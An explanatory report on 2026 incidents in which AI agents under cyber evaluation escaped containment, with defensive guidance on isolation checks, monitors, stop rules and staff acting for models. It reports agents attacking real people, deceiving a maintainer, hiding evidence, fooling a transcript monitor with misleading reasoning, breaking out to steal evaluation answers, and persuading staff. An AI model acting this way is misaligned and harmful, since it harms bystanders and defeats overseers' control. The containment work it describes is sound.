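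Opus 4.7 had assumed that it was allowed to attack the real company because the names matched. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The internal model continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop, which Anthropic had presented in July as a hopeful sign, may have been luck.

Anthropic is judging its own products, but the September findings are more credible because they are less flattering than the ones they replaced. They also weaken the company's July suggestion that the models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. That seems plausible for Opus 4.7 but is much less certain for Mythos 5, which took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs in a later simulated version of the task. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

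The same bias can mislead monitors. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

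### Internet access that AISI gave on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on a cyber range challenge. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. The network worked as AISI had configured it, giving the agents open internet access, and AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In the terms of AISI's sandboxing protocol, host isolation was strong and there was almost no network isolation.

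In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

A single Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the actions in one long effort. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer, a real person, into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to other people, hoping they would run its code. It left public notes for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or work with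 other agents in its own four incidents, so this behaviour was new even for Mythos 5.

The maintainer refused the code. Another member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that people use to hide where their traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the runs as they happened.

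The testers knew about the connection but misjudged what the agents would do with it. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also did not tell the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because it thought a model with safety training didn't need to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it had to leave the intended scope to solve the challenge. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

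Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network restrictions, but not by the result. His criticism is fair for this test, though AISI says it already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter controls, by the start of October.

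### AISI's follow-up on Mythos 5

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a study of how far the model's own failings had contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. According to the Indian Express, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful.

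Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm real people and then attacked anyway. When the researchers edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. When it gave a wrong reason, the mistake always favoured the attack. It sometimes concluded that a real target was simulated, but never that a simulated target was real. If the model were simply confused, it should have made both kinds of mistake.

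According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays of the incident, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Each replay started from a chosen point in the transcript, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the model would attack if it started the task from the beginning. In the original test, about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs contained an unsanctioned action of any kind.

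Järviniemi and colleagues argue that the model gave invalid reasons for saying that the people in these experiments were simulated, even if they were, and that it attacked even after saying that real people would suffer. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model writes that nothing is real. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

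Testers can't rely on warnings in the prompt for containment. AISI should clearly have told the agents to leave real people alone, but its follow-up experiments suggest that Mythos 5 might have ignored the instruction.

### A barrier that OpenAI's models broke

The models in OpenAI's July evaluation had no direct internet access, but they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*.

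The models then broke into Hugging Face and took answers to the evaluation from its production database. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and that the intrusion reached four accounts on four outside services. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

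Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's security team detected it independently, began to contain it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

That announcement led to most of what is known about the other cases. It prompted Anthropic's review, and Meta and OpenAI made their disclosures about Irregular after Anthropic made its own. Without Hugging Face's security team, Irregular's open connections might have stayed hidden much longer.

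Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack to see whether its own models would do the same. It gave them a task with no honest solution and told them that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count as solving it. It made the flaws easy to exploit in order to measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating in training makes such attacks more likely, though it can't establish why OpenAI's models behaved as they did.

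### Why 10 in 122 cannot be compared with 6 in 141,006

Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's July review found break-ins in about 0.004%, or one run in 23,500. Because the two organisations counted different things, the roughly 1,900-fold difference between these rates is very weak evidence that AISI's test was more dangerous.

| | AISI | Anthropic's July review |
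|---|---|---|
| Runs in the total | 122 runs of one challenge, on two ranges | 141,006 runs from its cyber evaluations |
| Internet access | Open in every run | Possible in every run, which is a looser condition |
| What the testers counted | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including failed attempts | Unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems |
| Runs that qualified | 10 | 6 |
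| How they searched | Software scanned every run and experts analysed them | An AI agent searched the transcripts and missed a relevant set |

The difference in counting rules probably matters most. The most serious attempts in AISI's tests failed, so its count of 10 runs would fall under Anthropic's rule, perhaps to very few. Anthropic's count of six would probably rise if it included every failed attempt to attack a real system.

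The totals also differ. Every AISI agent had open internet access and a hard task, and Mythos 5, the model most prone to misbehave, accounted for over a third of the runs. Anthropic's total includes any run in which a model could have got online, whether or not it had a reason to try. The fourth incident isn't among the 141,006 because it came from the transcripts that the first search missed.

Neither set of runs consists of independent trials. Some of AISI's agents picked up accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one bad run made others more likely. Four of Anthropic's six runs were repeats of a single challenge, so they shared its unlucky name.

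A fair comparison would need the same models and tasks, a connection known to be open, and one rule for what counts as a failure. Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because it mixes runs that could easily go wrong with runs that could not. Even if these low rates are accurate, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could still see some failures.

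### Which cases would an air gap have prevented?

An air gap as CNSS defines it, with the model, the harness and the practice network all inside it, would have stopped the outside attacks in all of these cases. The testers clearly needed isolation that strong only in OpenAI's case.

Anthropic thought Irregular's environments were cut off from the internet, and it believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if they had been. A firewall that blocked all egress could have isolated them without an air gap. But the two companies would have been very unlikely to misunderstand each other about an air gap, because a missing cable is much easier to confirm than a setting on somebody else's network.

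AISI could also have prevented its incident with ordinary network rules. It chose not to use them in this test because it wanted agents to have the resources of a real attacker. An air gap would have cut agents off from those resources, although staff could have carried in many of the tools beforehand.

OpenAI's testers had already cut off direct access, but their barrier failed because of an unknown flaw, so better configuration might not have helped. If there had been no physical connection to the outside, the models could have used the flaw only to reach another machine in the room.

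A full air gap would have been difficult to arrange for most of these tests. OpenAI could have put its own model inside one, but AISI was testing other companies' models, whose weights are not public, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to install copies on AISI's premises. Anthropic and Irregular would have had to put Anthropic's model and Irregular's practice network in the same place. Testers who can't arrange an air gap have to depend on software barriers, which some agents will try to get through. When Anthropic set coding tasks that could not be completed inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

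## How do testers check that isolation holds?

A misconfigured firewall can look just like a working one until something tries to cross it. Testers therefore try to cross the barriers themselves before a run, and watch from outside the sandbox while the agent works. They also keep records so that if they discover a fault months later, they can tell which runs it affected.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that the government now prefers the term "super intelligence"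 for advanced AI. He calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests.

The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They advise these organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the settings. This seems a sensible assumption after the summer's incidents, and it makes checks before a run much more important.

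### Before the run

A check has to start from where the agent will work. If a tester tries an outside address from an office laptop, the result describes the laptop's network. The script should run inside the sandbox, with the agent's own account and network settings, after the final configuration has loaded but before anyone connects the model. A reasonable sequence is:

1. Read back the network rules actually in force and compare them with the approved version.
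2. Try to reach a machine on the internet that the testers own, both by its name and by its numerical address. Every attempt should fail, and that machine's log should show that nothing arrived.
3. Try to reach a machine inside the practice network. This should succeed. If it doesn't, the failures in step 2 may only mean that the sandbox's network is broken.
4. Try each service on the allowlist, and confirm that the permitted requests work and the others don't.
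5. Compare the results with the prompt. If the prompt tells the model that it is offline, step 2 has to agree.
6. Set off a harmless alarm, then confirm that it reaches the person on duty and that the stop control ends a dummy task.

Steps 2 and 5 would very likely have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environments. The sequence takes little time once written, so testers can repeat it before every run. This is worth doing because a small change can undo a setting that worked the day before.

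Invented names need a separate check, more thorough than the one that failed at Irregular. Software can extract every domain, company, email address and package name from the scenario and search for each in public records. The search must run on a connected machine outside the exercise, since the sandbox is offline. Testers should repeat it shortly before the run, because somebody may have registered a name that was available when the scenario was written.

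It is safer to use domain names that strangers can't own. Internet standards reserve endings such as .test and .example, so nobody can register a domain under them. But these endings may reveal to the model that the target is invented. Testers who want an ordinary-looking name can register the domain themselves, so any stray traffic reaches their own machine.

Checking names prevents only one kind of accident. A model with an open connection can still attack something whose name is unrelated to the scenario, as two of Anthropic's models did.

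A script tests only the routes its author thought of. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They say testers should use AI systems for this only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. This restriction matters because an agent that succeeds in the test has escaped. It makes sense to use scripts and people first, then let an agent attack a copy of the environment that has no physical link to anything else.

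Even good checks can miss an unknown flaw. SC Media reports that OpenAI's models in July exploited a flaw in the proxy for a package registry, an intermediary that handles requests for software. A script that tried ordinary outside addresses would presumably have found them blocked and reported the environment as safe.

The last step before a run is a decision to accept the remaining risk. The US agencies want a structured risk assessment first, and want work to start only if senior leaders are satisfied with it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. One assessment may cover many runs, which saves paperwork, but it can easily become outdated, as AISI's did. An assessment should therefore name the models and tools it covers, and expire when either changes.

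### Failing closed

A control fails closed if it blocks activity when it stops working. It fails open if it lets the activity continue.

Suppose a service is meant to run each agent's job in a sandbox, but the sandbox software won't start on one machine. The service may fail open, running the job without protection and perhaps logging a warning that nobody reads until later, or it may fail closed and refuse the job. If a setting controls this, testers should check its default. They can then deliberately break the sandbox while a harmless job is waiting and see whether the job runs.

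METR's Hawk fails closed when it blocks a task that requests unauthorized internet access from starting. Docker fails open when a custom Inspect configuration omits the network setting, because the agent then goes online.

Agents should also be stopped if their monitor fails. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour by an agent. Without such a policy, testers could mistake a crashed monitor for a well-behaved agent, since neither produces alerts. The monitor can send a short signal every few seconds to a separate program that pauses the agents if the signals stop.

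The agent should also wait when a firewall's rules fail to load, a log server's disk is full, or nobody answers a request for human approval.

Failing closed causes delays. An evaluator can usually repeat an interrupted run, but organisers can't easily repeat an exercise with thousands of participants. They can reduce the disruption by pausing only the agents and letting the human teams continue. They should also decide beforehand who may override a block, because people under time pressure will be tempted to switch it off.

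### How much a second barrier helps

Testers can block egress twice, for example once on the machine that hosts the sandbox and again at the edge of the network. If each barrier fails in 1% of runs and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same run is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 run in 10,000

Two barriers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Barriers are often not independent. One person may have copied the same wrong address into both sets of rules, or both barriers may run software with the same flaw.

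The effect of a shared cause is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the proportion of runs in which the shared cause disables both barriers. In the remaining runs, each barrier fails independently with probability *q*. Then:

chance that both fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*²

The table keeps each barrier's overall failure rate at 1% and changes only how many of those failures have a shared cause.

| Share of each barrier's failures with a shared cause | How often both fail together |
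|---|---|
| None | 1 run in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 run in 925 |
| 50% | About 1 run in 200 |
| All | 1 run in 100 |

In the second row, a fairly small overlap makes double failures almost 11 times as common. Halving each barrier's failure rate, with a tenth of the failures still shared, would reduce double failures to about 1 run in 1,900, while removing the shared cause would reduce them to about 1 in 12,000. Testers therefore gain more from making the two barriers different than from improving both. They can run the barriers on different machines with different software, and have different people write each one's rules.

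The calculation is less reliable for an agent, because an agent doesn't fail at random. If it gets past the first barrier while pursuing a goal, it may work on the second until it finds a way through. The 1 in 10,000 figure suits accidental faults better than a determined attempt to escape.

When two barriers are both on, a blocked connection shows only that at least one of them works. To test each barrier, staff have to turn the other off briefly, and they should do this before they connect the model.

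### Watching the run from outside

An agent that controls a machine can change the records on that machine. The agencies therefore want monitors and logs placed where agents can't reach or interfere with them. National Law Review lists four layers that they want organisations to watch:

- The model. A monitor reads its reasoning and output, to notice a plan to leave the exercise.
- The harness. A monitor sees each tool call and can block it before it runs.
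- The host. A monitor follows the programs, files and accounts on the machine that runs the sandbox, to notice tampering.
- The network. A monitor records where each connection goes and how much data it carries, whatever the model has written about it.

The agencies also suggest canaries, such as a false password stored outside the agent's permitted area. If someone uses the password, an agent has probably crossed the boundary. Canaries produce few false alarms because nobody in the exercise has a reason to touch them, but they miss any agent that crosses the boundary without touching one.

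The TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the four layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other systems. The objection is strongest for an agent with accounts on real services, where the service's own log is useful evidence because the agent doesn't write it. On a closed range, the organisers own all the services and can collect those logs themselves.

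Until this summer, some testers did not watch their runs live, and nobody was doing so during AISI's July incident. Before restarting its riskiest cyber tests, AISI committed to tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of each evaluation, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. On 1 October, it announced that it had made all three changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and it describes this as the first phase of the work.

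Anthropic put a live monitor in the harness layer. On 31 August the company said it had resumed outside cyber testing with a new classifier in place, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Outside tests of unreleased models had been on hold for several weeks. The classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

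A classifier that stops a run when it detects an escape is much better than reading transcripts afterwards, when it is too late to prevent an attack. It can also catch an escape when the testers are wrong about whether their network is isolated. CNA gives no figures for how often the classifier misses an escape or stops a harmless run, so outsiders can't easily judge its reliability.

### When to stop

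A stop rule states what ends a run, who or what may end it, and how much else stops at the same time. Testers have to write it beforehand, because agents can do a lot of damage while people discuss what an alert means. SC Media reported about 17,600 agent actions in the three-day attack on Hugging Face, an average of more than 240 an hour, so taking an hour to respond to an alert would have allowed about 240 more actions.

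Automatic stops are appropriate for events that have no innocent explanation, such as a successful connection to an address off the allowlist or the use of a canary. A person can judge more ambiguous events, such as a strange remark in the model's reasoning, while the agent is paused.

The rule should depend on what crossed the boundary, regardless of why it crossed. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits. They treat an action caused by hostile text in the agent's input as instructed, so it doesn't count as the primary cause of such an incident. This definition may be useful for sorting reports, but it would be a bad trigger for a cyber exercise. If the red team plants text that leads a blue team's agent to attack a machine outside the range, that machine's owner suffers the same harm as in any other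 escape.

When an agent escapes, the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and investigating whether those agents were involved. At AISI, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had set up, so ending only the first run would have left those accounts available.

Staff also have to cancel any passwords and tokens that the agent obtained. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May warned that isolating one machine may not be enough when an agent has access to several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Something the agent started elsewhere may still be running after its own process has stopped.

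A stop rule that nobody has practised may fail in a real incident, so the agencies also recommend drills. A useful drill separately measures the time from the first forbidden action to the alert and the time from the alert to the last agent stopping. At AISI in July, the last agent stopped about an hour after the alert, which is reasonable for people responding to a surprise, but the alert came three days after the first forbidden action.

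### Can AI systems do the monitoring?

Chris Painter, METR's president, told the US Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test. Johnson reports that Painter attributed this to the volume of data. No staff could read hundreds of thousands of long transcripts as the agents produce them.

Johnson writes that the US guidance specifically cautions against relying only on AI systems for this work. The passage he quotes is narrower, telling organisations to test their control measures with both people and AI systems and limiting when AI systems may do so. Other parts of the guidance support his reading better. According to National Law Review, the agencies want people to verify the key facts after an incident and models from outside the original model's family to cross-check them. They also call for ordinary programmed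 monitors alongside real-time ones.

Anthropic's own tests justify this caution, since Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of the company's AI monitors. Such reasoning can't mislead an allowlist or a counter of outgoing data, because neither interprets what the model writes. The agencies also tell testers to treat a model's output as possibly hostile input to the monitor, and to test monitors as they would any other control.

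Using a judge from another model family should help for the same reason that using different kinds of barriers does. If a Claude model judges another Claude model, both may find the same bad argument convincing. Another company's model may still share some of those weaknesses, since developers train their models in similar ways on similar text.

People still have to review the alerts, most of which will probably be false. If one run in 10,000 is a real escape, and a monitor catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless runs, staff would have to look into about 100 false alarms to find it. This may be acceptable for a live monitor, since each false alarm interrupts only one run. Evaluators should record these runs as interrupted, because counting them as failures would make the model look less capable than it is.

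### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs and the testers find no crossing of the boundary. This doesn't show that the rate of crossings is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no crossings is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, testers find the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

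*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%

If no run crosses the boundary, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the crossing rate. The true rate may be much lower. But after 300 clean runs the limit is still 1 in 100, so a team planning 10,000 more can't rule out about 100 crossings. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that the testers would notice every crossing. If their monitors catch only half, the limit from the same 300 clean runs is about 2%.

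The weak assumption is again that the runs are independent. Three hundred runs behind one firewall test the same rules with 300 different sequences of commands, so a hole that none of these agents looked for would still be there for the next one. The limit also applies only to similar models and tasks. A newer model might cross the boundary far more often, so testers should start counting again when they change the model.

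### Keeping a record of each run

Testers can discover a fault in an environment long after the test. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, in a run from January. Testers who deleted their logs after 90 days would have had no logs of that run to search.

Testers need a record of each test because they can't count on a rerun to reproduce what happened. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop noted that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Anthropic could replay its models from chosen points only because it had the transcripts.

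SC Media's commentary proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, containing:

- the version of the environment or harness
- the network policy actually in effect
- the list of targets, or the range
- the model, and which of its safeguards were on
- whether the run shared equipment with other customers
- a reference to the stored logs

For the second item, the record should hold the rules as the pre-run check read them from the working system, along with the results of that check. A configuration file shows only what somebody intended, and in several of this year's cases the model was meant to be offline but was not.

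With such records, staff can trace a fault mostly by searching. Suppose an evaluator discovers that version 14 of its firewall template left a route open. Staff look up every run that used version 14, then check those runs' network logs for outside connections. Within a day or so, they can tell each customer whether its tests were affected and whether anything got out. Without the records, they have to work out from old messages and file dates which machines had which settings months earlier.

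The agencies want organisations to keep more than this when something goes wrong, including the model's weights, the test environment and the actions that a control rejected. Rejected actions are especially useful for improving containment because they reveal near-misses, which are much more common than escapes in a well-run test, and show which barrier stopped them. Time-stamped logs that nobody can alter undetected are also important, since investigators may need to work out whether an agent or a staff member acted first.

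Keeping complete logs from a security exercise for a long time is risky because they may contain passwords, network layouts and personal data, which make the archive itself a target. National Law Review advises organisations to reconcile these records with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. A workable compromise is to keep a short record of each run for years and the complete logs for a fixed period, which staff extend if a fault appears.

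Customers also need a right to the information. SC Media's commentary points out that many contracts require the evaluator to warn a customer only if something goes wrong in that customer's own test. It suggests requiring evaluators to report a serious defect in any shared system the customer's runs used, even if the defect surfaced during someone else's test. The customer could then ask which of its past runs were affected. This seems a modest demand, and it would help smaller customers most, since they are less able to find the affected runs themselves.

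### Restarting after a failure

After an incident, testers have to show that the repaired environment would have stopped it. The US agencies recommend rebuilding from verified copies of the software and weights, because an agent may have left something behind in the old ones. Staff then repeat the pre-run checks on the monitors, logs, allowlists and stop controls.

The agencies also suggest replaying the incident against the new controls. Staff feed the recorded actions into the rebuilt environment, with no route to the outside, and see which control reacts and how soon. If the replay gets as far as the original did, the repair hasn't worked. If the controls stop the replay, that is weaker evidence that the repair has worked, because an agent that meets the new barrier might try something else. Replays therefore work best alongside a fresh attempt to get out, made by people or another agent.

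Finally, somebody senior has to sign off on the remaining risk. The agencies want organisations to document this decision and write a report on the incident. If the incident occurred during a model's training, they also require that the recovery not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make that behaviour harder to detect. A developer who simply trained the model on examples its monitor had flagged could end up with a model that misbehaves in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

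## How can staff come to act on the model's behalf?

Network barriers can't stop staff from doing things outside the exercise that the model can't do itself. Staff act on the model's behalf when they carry out a request or proposal in the model's output, outside the boundary, without a separate decision by an authorised person. They may mean no harm, and the model may not be trying to escape. For example, a stuck agent might output a request for a missing file, and someone nearby might fetch it from outside.

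### When a decision counts as separate

Staff follow a model's advice in many exercises, often because the organisers want them to practise doing so. This becomes a containment problem only when nobody with the right authority has independently decided on the action.

A person's decision is separate from the model's if they have authority over the action, understand what it will do, and have a reason for it beyond the model's request. Suppose an agent on a practice network writes a script that closes a security hole, and an analyst thinks the script would also help on the company's real mail server. If the server's owner reads the script, tests it and decides to install it, the company has used the model's advice. If the analyst installs it because the model recommended it, the analyst has acted on the model's behalf, even if the script works.

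Seniority isn't enough, because a manager who signs a request without reading it hasn't used their authority to decide. The CNSS definition of a logical perimeter likewise requires a reliable review.

### Five forms

- Looking something up for the model. An agent in an offline evaluation can't identify a piece of software and asks which version has a certain flaw. The tester searches on a phone and types in the answer. This spoils the score, and the search may reveal details of the exercise to an outside company.
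- Running its code on a connected machine. A script fails in the sandbox because a software library is missing. An engineer runs it on an office laptop to see whether it works there, and the laptop is on the internet.
- Carrying its files out. The model produces a report with an attached program and suggests sending both to a colleague. A participant copies the folder to a USB drive without checking what the program does.
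- Approving its requests without reading them. The harness pauses before each risky command and waits for a person. After a hundred harmless commands, the operator clicks "approve" on one that contacts a machine outside the range.
- Arguing for looser limits because it asked. The model's output repeatedly blames slow progress on a blocked website. An operator asks exercise control to add the site to the allowlist, but can't explain what the exercise would gain.

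Loosening a limit may do the most damage, because it affects every later run and its record looks like an ordinary decision. A request for the website is legitimate if the operator has worked out independently that the exercise needs it, so exercise control has to ask for the reason.

### Helpfulness and deadlines

Many exercise staff, including Elastic's support team at Defence Cyber Marvel, help participants as part of their job. A request from an agent can look much like one from a participant, so staff who are used to solving problems may help the agent too. This explanation is based more on common sense than on experiments.

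Deadlines are a plausible cause because checking takes time, and testers such as Irregular work to tight schedules. But experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that people made errors they would probably have avoided without the AI. Clear cases occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these cases more frequent, though there may have been too few to detect an effect. It did seem to make people follow wrong advice more closely.

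*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people who had less time for their final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion. They resisted it better in tasks that required more reasoning, such as spatial puzzles. A rushed operator may therefore still think carefully about a problem that requires reasoning, but approve a routine file transfer without much thought.

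### Trust in a tool that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, divides the resulting errors into the two standard kinds. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an operator assumes that a command is in scope because the harness raised no warning. In an error of commission, people follow a wrong recommendation, as when an operator runs a harmful script on the model's advice.

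Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, published between January 2015 and April 2025. Healthcare was the most common setting, with 11 studies. One of these, by Dratsch and colleagues, shows how quickly trust can form. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct so that the system would look credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

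| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An exercise can easily follow the same pattern, with a morning of good advice before the first bad suggestion. The percentages don't apply to an exercise, because the researchers invented the AI's suggestions and made an unusually large share of them wrong, and because a radiologist who accepts a bad rating isn't breaking a rule about where files may go.

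Romeo and Conti also cite three studies that found no evidence of the bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, people followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype they already held. If exercise staff behave similarly, the riskiest requests may be the ones that suit them, such as a request for a shortcut that would let a tired team finish.

Trusting the model is a hard habit to break because it is often the right choice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. But when they judged that a source cited by the model supported its answer, they resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 92% when they saw no such support. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because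 they had already accepted the answer. Even so, a reference attached to a model's request is a poor substitute for checking the request.

### Approvals that become a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more specific problem, approval fatigue, in which people see so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file.

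Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can push back. But they may reject a plan as a matter of taste, which makes the two rates hard to compare.

Anthropic gathered better evidence in a controlled study, for which it hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

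About 17% of testers refused when the dangerous command came early in the session, but only about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but part of it could be because the testers who click fastest also get through the most requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic therefore had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also had no data of their own at risk, and might have been more careful at work.

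An operator in a cyber exercise has a harder job than these testers because attacks are routine there, and the only thing wrong with a request may be its target. If one request in 500 is out of scope, an operator who approves them all is right 99.8% of the time. Spending 30 seconds on each would take more than four hours. People understandably stop reading, so a log that lists a human approval for every command may reflect very little human judgement.

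Some users go further and remove the permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands typed into the system's command line, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Most of these users are working on their own projects and are entitled to take that risk. An exercise operator who did the same would be loosening a limit that exercise control is responsible for setting.

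### Can a model talk staff round?

So far, the model has only had to make a request, but it might also persuade someone who was inclined to refuse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The researchers released the study in June 2026 and later extended it. Several of them work at AISI, which funded the study.

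The researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how much further the AI systems moved people's ratings than each group of human persuaders did.

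| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 points |

The human debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, with further bonuses for each conversation. Forty-three of them later came back for coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed.

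Among people who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

In the fourth experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to one of 18 professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

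Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation. This is only slightly reassuring for containment, because a person who opens a connection five minutes after a conversation does the damage before the effect has time to fade.

More worryingly, staff may not notice a false justification. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

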